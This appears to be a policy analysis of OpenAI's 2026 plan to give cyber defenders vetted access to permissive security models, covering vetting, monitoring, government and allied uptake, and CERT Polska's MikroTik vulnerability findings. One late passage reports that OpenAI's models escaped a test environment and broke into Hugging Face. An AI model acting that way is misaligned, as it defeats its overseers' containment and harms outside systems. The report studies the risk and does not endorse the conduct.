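The error about small operators matters most because it hides the part of the plan that depends on other companies. OpenAI caused some of the confusion. Willison had found its April 14 announcement of the new tiers "difficult to follow", and Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber a day after the plan came out. Nextgov covered the plan and the model together, as did PYMNTS's *OpenAI Will Arm Critical Cyber Defenders With Frontier Model*.

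### The charge of inconsistency

Altman's announcement about GPT-5.5-Cyber also drew the sharpest criticism of those weeks. He had earlier called Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and on April 29 OpenAI argued in the plan against confining such models to a few selected organizations. The next day, Altman wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders". On May 1, The Register published *OpenAI locks GPT-5.5-Cyber behind velvet rope* (2026), whose headline continued "despite slamming Anthropic for doing exactly that".

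OpenAI's best defense is that any qualified security professional could verify their identity and join TAC without an invitation, whereas Glasswing had a fixed list of members. OpenAI had also released the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 to the public a week before Altman's post. It nearly matched Mythos Preview on the simulated company attack and did better on a range of the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). So OpenAI was selling everyone a model about as skilled as Mythos Preview, with safeguards, and restricting only the version that refused less, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview itself.

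The reply works less well for GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model The Register was writing about. According to Axios, the limited preview was for people who protect critical infrastructure and had approval for TAC's highest tier. That tier was "open to any qualified applicant", but OpenAI decided who qualified. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos Preview. Both companies, then, had a similarly capable model that refused few requests, and both gave it to a small part of the security profession.

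Anthropic's list also changed over time. It had a route for open-source maintainers from the start, and by June it had grown to about 200 organizations. By then, Anthropic was also working on a formal program for deciding who could use its less restricted models.

"Exactly that" is therefore unfair as a description of TAC as a whole but roughly accurate for GPT-5.5-Cyber in its first weeks. The limited release does not contradict the plan, which calls for stricter vetting of more permissive models.

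Altman's remark is harder to defend, even given the difference between tiers and lists. If Anthropic was marketing when it cited the danger of misuse, so was OpenAI, which had cited the same danger since February to justify TAC's checks. Altman may have objected only to how loudly Anthropic advertised the danger. In that case he did not contradict himself, but his objection would have no bearing on whether Anthropic was right to limit access. The institute's results suggest that the skills Anthropic warned about were real.

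Both companies have a commercial motive. Axios observed in June that selective access let them keep dangerous skills away from criminals while making money from their strongest models, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing.

### Assessments by outside specialists

Few outside specialists assessed the plan itself. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon 2026), which Lawfare published on June 8, is the most substantial assessment. Jam Kraprayoon is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Shaun Ee used to work. They compare restricted access to models to a quarantine during a pandemic, which gives people time they must then use to develop and distribute vaccines. In their view, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered "a concrete strategy for turning model access into defensive capacity" for the organizations that needed it most.

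They propose a government-backed program modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. It would have three stages:

1. Decide which defenders and which widely shared software need help first.
2. Turn the models into tools that work in a particular setting. A national laboratory could test a tool on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a water plant's control system, before anyone connects it to a real plant.
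3. Get the tools into use, for example by paying for engineers to work alongside the staff of a hospital or utility.

The second stage has a precedent in a US health research program called UPGRADE, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

The criticism of OpenAI is mostly fair, because the company doesn't say in the plan who would adapt the tools to a water plant or pay for the staff to run them. It had thought about more than access, though, since it offers government users technical support and names the kinds of intermediary that could reach small operators.

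Ee and Kraprayoon would also set different priorities. They distinguish companies with many customers from operators whose failure would do the most damage. OpenAI gives priority to the first group and, among sectors, starts with finance, because it is a prime target and important to global stability. Ee and Kraprayoon would put energy, water, transport and communications first among civilian sectors. They mention the financial sector as a better-funded competitor for scarce security staff and a possible source of money for the program. Their order seems better suited to a public program, since banks can pay for their own defense and a small water utility often cannot. OpenAI's order is easier to carry out quickly, because banks already have the staff to use the models.

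They approve of OpenAI's intention to extend TAC to allies ("This instinct is right") but add that allies would need working tools and engineers as well as models and credits. They also do not oppose restricting access. In May 2025 they had proposed small coalitions of AI companies and major software makers, much like Glasswing. They acknowledge that restrictions delay useful products, make AI companies' claims harder to verify, and divide organizations into those with access and those without.

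The policy memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* does not discuss the plan, but it describes gaps in both companies' programs. Its authors, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, say Mythos Preview costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which would be a serious problem for a hospital with thousands of devices to check. They also say Glasswing and TAC concentrate on finding flaws, while hospitals and utilities need advice on which flaws matter and what to do when patching is impossible. These organizations need their systems running all day and cannot install every patch. Kraprayoon co-wrote both pieces, so they are not independent opinions.

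Jonny Scott, who heads security advice at Phoenix Software, sides with Anthropic in *Why Anthropic's closed approach may be safer than OpenAI's* (2026). He also leaves the plan out and compares only the two programs. He thinks it safer to repair the Linux kernel and the main browsers before a model with these skills leaks or a malicious group builds one. He rightly asks how good OpenAI's verification is but doesn't try to answer.

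Scott's argument relies partly on a mistake. He writes that OpenAI was giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified defenders, but OpenAI gave that figure for TAC as a whole. The article was also out of date when it appeared on June 9, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Security teams may have cared less than commentators about the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks before the plan, CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown* argued that which company would win was the least of security teams' concerns.

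### The risk of relying on intermediaries

TechInformed went further than the other early reports by asking what the plan would mean for companies that run OpenAI's model on behalf of others. If a managed security provider runs the model for 200 small hospitals, for example, OpenAI vets the provider, and the provider has to make sure that its staff use the model properly and that nobody steals their logins. TechInformed concluded that relying on intermediaries could reach more small operators but "shifts more oversight risk" onto the intermediaries. It advised companies to treat membership more like privileged access to a sensitive system than an ordinary software subscription.

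Its evidence concerns remote monitoring and management tools, which service providers install on customers' computers to maintain them remotely. An attacker who controls such a tool can also access those computers remotely, and the activity may look like routine maintenance. Guardz, a security vendor, reported that abuse of these tools was the largest campaign against computers and other devices in its 2026 dataset, with 26% of detections. The tools included ScreenConnect, AteraAgent and MeshAgent. Microsoft reported in March that malware disguised as workplace apps had installed such tools to maintain access to company systems.

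The two reports show that attackers like to use the same tools as intermediaries, but they don't show that intermediaries are bad at overseeing those tools. Guardz has a commercial interest in the threat, and its figure is a share of the detections in its own data, not a count of the service providers that attackers broke into. An attacker can also trick an employee into installing a remote management tool without involving the provider, as in the case Microsoft described.

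Just Security provides better evidence for TechInformed's point. It reports that the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview did so through one of Anthropic's vendors. This happened even though Anthropic had kept its list of members short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue more generally that restricted access is only as secure as the AI developer, its contractors and every partner organization.

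Attackers can break into networks through security products. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks, where many security products sit. The hacking group Volt Typhoon got into critical networks through flaws in equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti and OpenAI's partner Cisco.

Using intermediaries can still be reasonable, because the alternative is to give each small hospital its own account, and a hospital without security staff would probably protect an account worse than a specialist company would. But an attacker who breaks into one provider may reach all of its customers, so OpenAI has reason to demand more from an intermediary than from a company that defends only itself.

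In the plan, OpenAI comes closest to addressing this risk when it says it is working with customers that do a lot of security work so that they "collectively have insight" into possible abuse. It doesn't say what an intermediary must record or report about its work for others. The risk was fairly small until the partner program began in late June.

### Support from partners

The companies best placed to become intermediaries were also among OpenAI's public supporters. The 17 companies OpenAI named in April had signed up before the plan appeared, so being listed does not show that they endorsed it. They stood to gain from the program, since a vendor with early access can improve its products before its rivals do. In June, Axios wrote that security companies had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure and now also competed on access to models. A vendor with early access may hesitate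 to criticize the company that controls it.

A company's support for TAC does not show that it preferred OpenAI's approach to Anthropic's, because it made sense for security vendors to join both programs. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* names Cisco and CrowdStrike as OpenAI's partners in May, and both also belonged to Anthropic's Glasswing.

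## Whether vetting admits defenders and stops abuse

Most security professionals do not work for one of OpenAI's named partners, so they have to apply for access. OpenAI can make a mistake by rejecting a genuine defender or by giving a permissive model to someone who will misuse it. It changed its checks several times between May and December 2026, mostly making them stricter. There is more public evidence about defenders who lost access than about abusers who gained it.

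### How people and organizations apply

By late 2026, an individual could apply for Daybreak Blue, the level for common defensive work. OpenAI describes the steps on its help page:

1. The applicant, who must be at least 18, signs in to an account with an eligible paid plan.
2. They turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key.
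3. They save their recovery keys and sign in again, because the new setting logs them out of every device.
4. They verify their identity.
5. They choose the physical key they will use for Daybreak and check the result.

Completing every step does not guarantee approval. After a member is approved, the model still refuses as usual unless the member turns Daybreak on for a request.

An employee can start an organization's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it, according to another version of OpenAI's help page. OpenAI may ask about the organization's security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. The administrator then decides which staff and projects get access. Daybreak Red, the level for exploit development and penetration testing, needs a separate approval with stronger verification. A commercial contract with OpenAI does not guarantee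 access to either level.

In April, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. They later got their own application form, but OpenAI has not explained whether the review is different.

An identity document shows who a person is, but not what they do for a living or what they plan to do with the model. OpenAI relies largely on the applicant's own statement of intended use. A false statement breaks the contract, but that would deter a security company more than a criminal.

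The last part of the decision is a matter of judgment. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as telling reporters in April that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But one factor on the help page is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a freelance researcher cannot know how OpenAI would rate them on that.

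### One request at three levels

On May 7, OpenAI published three levels of access that apply the plan's principle of stricter checks for more permissive models. The table compares how each level handles OpenAI's React2Shell requests, first to demonstrate the flaw and then to try the attack on a live server.

| Level on May 7 | Write the demonstration | Try it on a live server | Closest level from August |
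|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Blocks the request or offers safer help | No example given | Standard access |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Writes and tests it | Declines and offers to check the user's own systems | Daybreak Blue |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Prepares the attack and runs it on a practice server | Daybreak Red |

OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. At that level its safeguards still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

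The request for a live test gave the server's address but no evidence that the user owned the server or had permission to attack it, and GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack anyway. At the top level of access, therefore, OpenAI relies mainly on choosing the right users and on noticing later if it chose wrongly. It acknowledged in the same post that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorization.

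At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber gave defenders more permission rather than more capability. An update on June 22 made it more permissive and more capable. According to Axios, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The difference is fairly small, so the main benefit of the top level was still permission.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

On August 10, OpenAI divided the program into Blue and Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. Blue members got the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests. The model still refused some of these requests because of its training.

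OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test, which means that nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. The test is not a fair measure of Blue's value, because OpenAI designed Blue for simpler work such as reviewing code and analyzing malware. The announcement gives no completion rate for that work. Even users who had passed the strictest vetting could not get help from GPT-5.5-Cyber with about 43% of the advanced requests. OpenAI said security researchers had complained about this.

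A higher completion rate is an improvement only if the people asking are honest. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user wants a program that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. A penetration tester might need this to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to get into a victim's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while the other models refused. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft for TAC members, but it is impossible to tell from the wording of this request whether the user is a thief.

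In August, OpenAI offered both Blue and Red access to approved individuals and organizations. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red access as an exception. Blue members got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but on Astra and the later models they faced the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

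OpenAI had reason to be cautious because Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced security features. But an independent researcher who passed every check in December got fewer refusals only on models that OpenAI had already surpassed, which falls short of the plan's aim of getting the best tools to defenders quickly.

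The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, has further checks. An organization in Red needs separate approval to use it, and those using it through the API (the interface for connecting their own software) can connect only from network addresses they registered in advance. OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user makes a risky request (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

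### What account security adds

Vetting is of little use if a criminal can steal an approved member's login, which is why the June 1 rule made Advanced Account Security compulsory for individuals using the most permissive models.

OpenAI then made the rule stricter. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that the company announced in July that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 or return to default access. OpenAI later extended the deadline to October 1 for existing members, according to the help page. Passkeys that sync between devices do not qualify, probably because someone who broke into the syncing account could copy them, whereas stealing a hardware-backed passkey would require getting the physical key.

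The requirement protects genuine members' accounts but doesn't stop a member who joined in order to misuse the model. It is also little evidence of whether OpenAI fulfilled the plan's wider aim of protecting ordinary users' accounts. Security professionals are the easiest group to persuade to use hardware keys, and OpenAI gave them no choice, so their use of the setting doesn't show that households have adopted it.

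### Monitoring after approval, and its cost to privacy

OpenAI also monitors what members do. Its *Cybersecurity checks* page for API developers says that automated systems look for suspicious activity and can temporarily cut off access once it passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI does not disclose. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organization, so a security team could lose access during an incident because of one colleague's activity.

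This kind of monitoring works best with a record of past requests. A single request to examine a program for flaws could be innocent, but fifty such requests about fifty unrelated companies' software would look more like an attacker choosing targets. Under zero data retention, OpenAI has no record that would show the pattern, which explains why in April it was wary of zero-retention customers and of access through other companies' platforms. Zero-retention customers also face extra checks on each request, which can stop an answer partway through.

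Defenders have good reasons to want zero data retention. Their requests may contain a client's source code or describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a store of such requests would be valuable to a thief.

By August, OpenAI had become more flexible about outside platforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering Daybreak Blue and Red on its Bedrock service on August 12. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, GPT-5.6-Cyber is limited to eligible customers, who do not have to share their data with OpenAI. When AWS's classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and processes it automatically, though customers can ask for zero data retention (AWS, 2026). AWS thus took over part of the monitoring. This is reasonable if AWS tells OpenAI about customers who misuse the models, but the announcement does not state whether it does.

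In late October, OpenAI began telling Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including their safeguards, even if members had opted out of sharing. This caused an open dispute over privacy, and some members feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Individual members therefore cannot stop OpenAI from examining some of their work for safety purposes, which may put off researchers who handle confidential material.

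### Defenders who were shut out

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were still getting high refusal rates in August from frontier models, not only OpenAI's.

The best-documented loss of access happened on August 19. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users wrote that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from accounts OpenAI had approved. One had had access for a single day. A second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), came from a user who had been a member for more than a month. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and advised the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and the staff said they could not change that result or restore the earlier approval.

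OpenAI replied on the forum that the issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI wrote that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," it added, and apologized for the disruption.

OpenAI did not say in its explanation whether the affected members had been eligible. It removed them after correcting the process and made them apply again under its current requirements, which suggests that the faulty process may have approved people without checking them properly. The replacement process may also have had faults. One user wrote that their application failed even though the identity check succeeded, and others could not start the process.

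The posts are first-hand, and OpenAI's reply confirms the main event, but the posters are mostly anonymous and say little about their work. The posts show that approved users lost access because of OpenAI's mistake. They do not show that OpenAI singled out security researchers or how many of the users were genuine defenders.

The incident also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI handles mistakes, because at the time a person who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not explain the decision. By contrast, even an API customer whom the monitoring system suspends for suspected misuse can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI could have improved the process with little effort by offering one retry with a human reviewer, at least to people it had approved before.

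### Abuse by approved members

None of the OpenAI threat reports discussed here describes a TAC or Daybreak member using approved access for an attack. This is only weak evidence that the vetting works, because the reports were not about the program and most of the enforcement they describe predates it.

Nimmo (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that since February 2024 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. The abuse included scams, influence operations and malicious cyber activity. He found that the people behind the networks were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. But he was writing in October 2025, four months before TAC began and six months before OpenAI offered its first permissive security model, so his finding can't be carried over to people with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

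The next two reports are not much more help, since neither separates vetted users from the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also came out less than three weeks after TAC started, and its case studies are mostly about scams and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

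Abuse could get past the checks in at least three ways. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service could apply through a plausible company or a real person with a clean record. An employee of an approved organization could misuse its access, or someone could get in through a contractor, as the group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. An honest member could use a model for a legitimate test, and the model could end up acting on systems outside the agreed scope.

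Vetting users does not stop a model from going beyond their instructions. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company added a simulation of the incident to GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model to stay within the user's instructions. OpenAI also encourages members to use a setting that reviews risky actions before the model carries them out.

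### The missing error rates

OpenAI has published tests of how well its classifiers grade text, including the mixed results for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Its announcements and help pages for the vetting program include no comparable figures on how well OpenAI judges people.

An invented example shows why both error rates matter. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If vetting stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others, it keeps out 90 attackers and 495 defenders, and lets in 10 attackers. This could be worthwhile if each attacker would do serious harm with the model, but it would not be if the attackers could download a similar open-weight model the same day.

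Four figures, separated by level of access, would go a long way toward settling whether OpenAI's vetting works:

- The share of legitimate applicants it refuses. The overall refusal rate would not be enough, since many of those refused may deserve it. A second reviewer would have to reexamine a random sample of refusals without seeing the original decision.
- The share of malicious applicants it admits. OpenAI could measure this by paying outside testers to apply with false credentials or front companies.
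- The number of members it has removed for abuse, and how long each had access before OpenAI noticed. This would give a minimum for the abuse that got through, though not the total.
- The share of suspensions it later reversed, which would show how often monitoring interrupts honest work.

OpenAI could publish all four without naming a member or revealing the thresholds that trigger a review. The test with false applicants would be the most informative, because it does not depend on OpenAI catching the people its vetting missed.

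## Whether governments and small operators got access

In April, OpenAI promised to open TAC to US governments within days, to reach small operators through intermediaries, and to include allies over time. By December it had offered cheaper access to every US government body it could verify, and several allied agencies were using its models. There is much less evidence that water utilities, hospitals or small towns were using them. Most of the documented fixes come from European cyber agencies.

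### The offer to US governments

Some government bodies had access by the end of the summer, but it is unclear whether any state agency or town had a working account by mid-May, the date the plan's wording implied. In early September, OpenAI listed defense and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users. A week later, it wrote that government defenders were using Daybreak to research vulnerabilities, analyze malware and develop security tools, but it named none of them and gave no start date.

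OpenAI made its clearest commitment on September 10, in an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. It offered state, local and tribal governments the same terms, which run from October 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028.

| | Standard commercial terms | Government terms |
|---|---|---|
| License | $15 per user per month | $0, with no minimum commitment |
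| Usage | Full price | Half price |
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI decides on each application | Approval for every verified government entity, at half price |
| Daybreak Red | Separate approval, full price | Separate request, full price |

The license gives an employee an account, and the usage charge covers the work the models do. For a city with 200 employee accounts, the licenses would otherwise cost 200 × $15 × 27 = $81,000 over the whole period. The city still pays for usage, at half the standard price. If its employees used $5,000 worth of the models each month at standard prices, it would pay $67,500 over the 27 months.

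The free license matters much less to a small security team. A town with three users would save only $1,215, while searching a large body of code can be expensive even when few people run it. The usage discount is worth more to such a town. The remaining bill is hard to predict, so OpenAI promises usage estimates and spending controls. Federal agencies may also save less than the list prices suggest, because they already had an offer from 2025.

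Approval for Blue is a concession, because OpenAI can turn down companies that apply. But for more advanced work, such as confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw, a state team may need Red, for which it pays full price. OpenAI also advertised the agreement as a way to get GPT-6 Astra, although as of November, Blue did not reduce that model's refusals.

OpenAI says the eligible public workforce is about 23 million people and that more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. Neither number measures how many government defenders use Daybreak. The second includes people who do no security work, such as the CDC staff OpenAI cites, who use ChatGPT to summarize medical literature.

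### How much the $1 billion is worth

A week before the GSA agreement, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets. It gave priority to water and wastewater systems, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program was to start in the United States and reach partner countries "in the coming weeks". OpenAI aimed for defenders to use the money within six months, or by early March 2027.

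OpenAI describes the $1 billion in two ways in the same announcement. At the top, it covers subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, but further down it covers subsidized access alone. News reports also differed. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn*, wrote that OpenAI would spend the money on subsidizing access, while the headline of *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described it as "AI credits".

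A credit may cost OpenAI much less than its face value. Suppose a scan of a utility's code has a list price of $10,000, OpenAI charges the utility $2,000, and the computing costs OpenAI $4,000. The subsidy is $8,000 measured against the list price, but OpenAI loses only $2,000. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement whether it counts the discount from list price or its own loss, and it has not made clear whether the government discounts count toward the $1 billion.

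By early December, half of the six months had passed, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much defenders had used.

The target is ambitious. When OpenAI made the pledge, it counted 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" in Daybreak. If they shared the money equally, each would have to use $500,000 in six months. Many probably don't qualify for the subsidy, and a utility with one IT employee could hardly use that much. To meet the target, OpenAI would need either many thousands of small recipients or a smaller number of heavy users. Because the target is for money used, it also gives OpenAI a reason to favor heavy users, since organizations with their own security staff can use up credits faster.

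The figure of 2,000 is evidence of growth, because in April OpenAI had aimed for hundreds of teams. The number of separate organizations may be lower, since one company may have several workspaces. OpenAI's examples of approved users were cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. OpenAI did not say how many were utilities, hospitals, schools or towns.

OpenAI also announced more than 35 partner products and services that use its Daybreak models. These are closer to the plan's idea of intermediaries, and a service that the partner runs could suit a small utility well. But OpenAI says the range brings its models to "the enterprise", which usually means large companies. Without customer numbers, the announcement shows only that more vendors could reach small operators and that more vendors share the risks of acting as intermediaries.

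### Water systems and the MS-ISAC pilot

OpenAI's most specific help for small operators came after attacks on US water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI, teams used this support to review code and system settings, check findings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked while water service continued.

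If that account is accurate, at least some water systems went from getting access to making repairs, as the plan intended. However, OpenAI did not name a utility, give the number of fixes or say how much of the credit the teams used. It is also unclear whether the $1 million was for each recipient or shared among them. The help came after the attacks, so it is little evidence of whether OpenAI could have reached the same utilities beforehand.

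OpenAI has also been meeting utilities more regularly. Its second gathering, in the week of the pledge, drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia whose organizations serve more than half of the US population. Participants do not necessarily have access to the models.

The pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is better suited to small operators. MS-ISAC gives thousands of public bodies threat intelligence and help with incidents, and its members include utilities, public hospitals and schools. OpenAI planned to give an initial group of public sector and water defenders Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help.

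The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, described the project as an evaluation of what AI can do for such organizations. The center planned to include participants of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience, and to publish guidance, lessons and recommendations. Including a range of participants is sensible, because results from a large state agency would be a poor guide for a rural water district. The center did not announce how many organizations would take part or when it would report.

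Training matters here mainly because security staffs are small. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Researchers also found that 35% of local governments met a benchmark for mature security practices, compared with 46% of state governments. They attributed the gap partly to the states' larger technology budgets. Tyler Scarlotta, who manages member programs at the center, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee with many daily tasks.

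An AI model could save that employee a lot of time by sorting alerts or explaining a flaw, but it could also find more problems than they can fix. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* adds that many operators need more workers who understand the physical equipment they protect. A wrong change to a pump controller could interrupt the water supply, which is more serious than a mistake that might take a town's website offline for an hour.

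MS-ISAC, the best-known network for state and local defenders, lost federal support before the plan came out. In 2025 CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security, which runs the network, and moved to grants, free tools and direct assistance. A spokesperson for the center warned that the cuts would make state and local governments more vulnerable to foreign attackers. In the plan, OpenAI still counted on CISA-supported programs as one way to reach small operators. Its pilot reached MS-ISAC more than four months after the plan.

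### Allied governments

OpenAI promised less to allies than to US governments, yet the evidence that it kept this promise is better. The April briefings for the other Five Eyes members were meant to get them vetted and signed up, according to Axios. In OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on July 8, the company wrote that it had formed TAC partnerships during the past month with:

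- Australia and Canada
- Japan and South Korea
- France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands
- EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency

OpenAI described its work with the United Kingdom separately, as a growing partnership on cybersecurity, testing and evaluation. The post does not mention New Zealand, the remaining Five Eyes member, though New Zealand may have had access in some other way. OpenAI did not say what its Asian partners were using the models for.

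CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, got access in July, according to *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership* (Mills, 2026). In September, the team reported that it had used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol (CERT Polska, 2026). A foreign government team was therefore using one of OpenAI's most permissive models within a few months of the plan. On October 23, OpenAI signed a wider research agreement with NASK, the institute to which CERT Polska belongs.

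On September 23, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. The country's national response team had handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation was using Daybreak by mid-November, according to *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026). OpenAI had said in early September that it would extend its subsidies to partner countries, but it is unclear whether Ukraine received one.

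NATO is the largest user for which OpenAI has given a figure. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access. Participants in Crossed Swords, a NATO-linked exercise held in Tallinn in early November, also used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations.

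The token count shows that NATO institutions were doing more than trying out the models, but it is a poor measure of how much the models helped with defense because it includes input as well as output. An agent that rereads the same code at every step may use billions of tokens and find nothing. "Up to" also means that 300 billion was the total for the busiest month, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify which period the figure covers.

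NATO seems to have still been working out what this usage was worth. Dylan Browne, the agency's head, said it would learn more about token consumption and costs as it expanded its use. He expected this to help it compare competing products and make better purchasing decisions.

Allies also have reason to worry about depending on an American company. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and a similar order to OpenAI would stop CERT Polska's work with the company's models. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, argued that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security, though she did not mention the Anthropic order. She wanted the EU to build its own AI-powered cyber defenses while using existing tools quickly.

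### From access to repaired systems

The table lists what each group is known to have achieved with its access. For some groups, the only public evidence is that they use the models.

| User | Reported work | Reported fixes |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska | Found six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software | MikroTik released fixes; the number of updated routers is unknown |
| ENISA | Found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use | Fixes are available for all four |
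| ENISA and CERT-EU | Reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models | No total |
| US water utilities and states | Reviewed code and settings after attacks | OpenAI reports that teams confirmed fixes but gives no number |
| US government defenders | Faster and better security research, according to OpenAI | None |
| NATO | Up to 300 billion tokens a month | None |
| Ukraine | Uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure | None |
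| MS-ISAC pilot | No results | None |

CERT Polska's work is the best documented, and the team published its own account. Its researchers built an isolated laboratory with MikroTik machines and documentation, and chose which parts of RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment, to examine. AI agents then automated the laboratory and searched those parts systematically under the researchers' supervision. The team checked the findings on real systems.

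CERT Polska said two of the six vulnerabilities were critical. An attacker could combine two flaws to take over a router without logging in if its SSH service, which administrators use for remote control, was exposed to the internet. CERT Polska called this attack MikroTrick.

Attackers had been taking over MikroTik routers since at least September 2, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). MikroTik did not release fixes until September 3, according to its *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026). Mills writes that MikroTik patched the flaws before anyone exploited them, but CERT Polska's warning contradicts this. CERT Polska did confirm that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen.

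Each owner then had to install the update. On September 5, the Shadowserver Foundation found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. Shadowserver did not check whether the devices were vulnerable, so some may already have had the fix. MikroTik said most configurations were not at risk.

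An update does not undo a break-in, so CERT Polska advised owners of compromised routers to change their keys and other secrets and to be careful about restoring old backups. On October 6, MikroTik corrected its information about which version fixed one of the six flaws, so owners who had updated in September may have needed a later version. CISA added two of the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack on September 10 and a third on September 25, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026).

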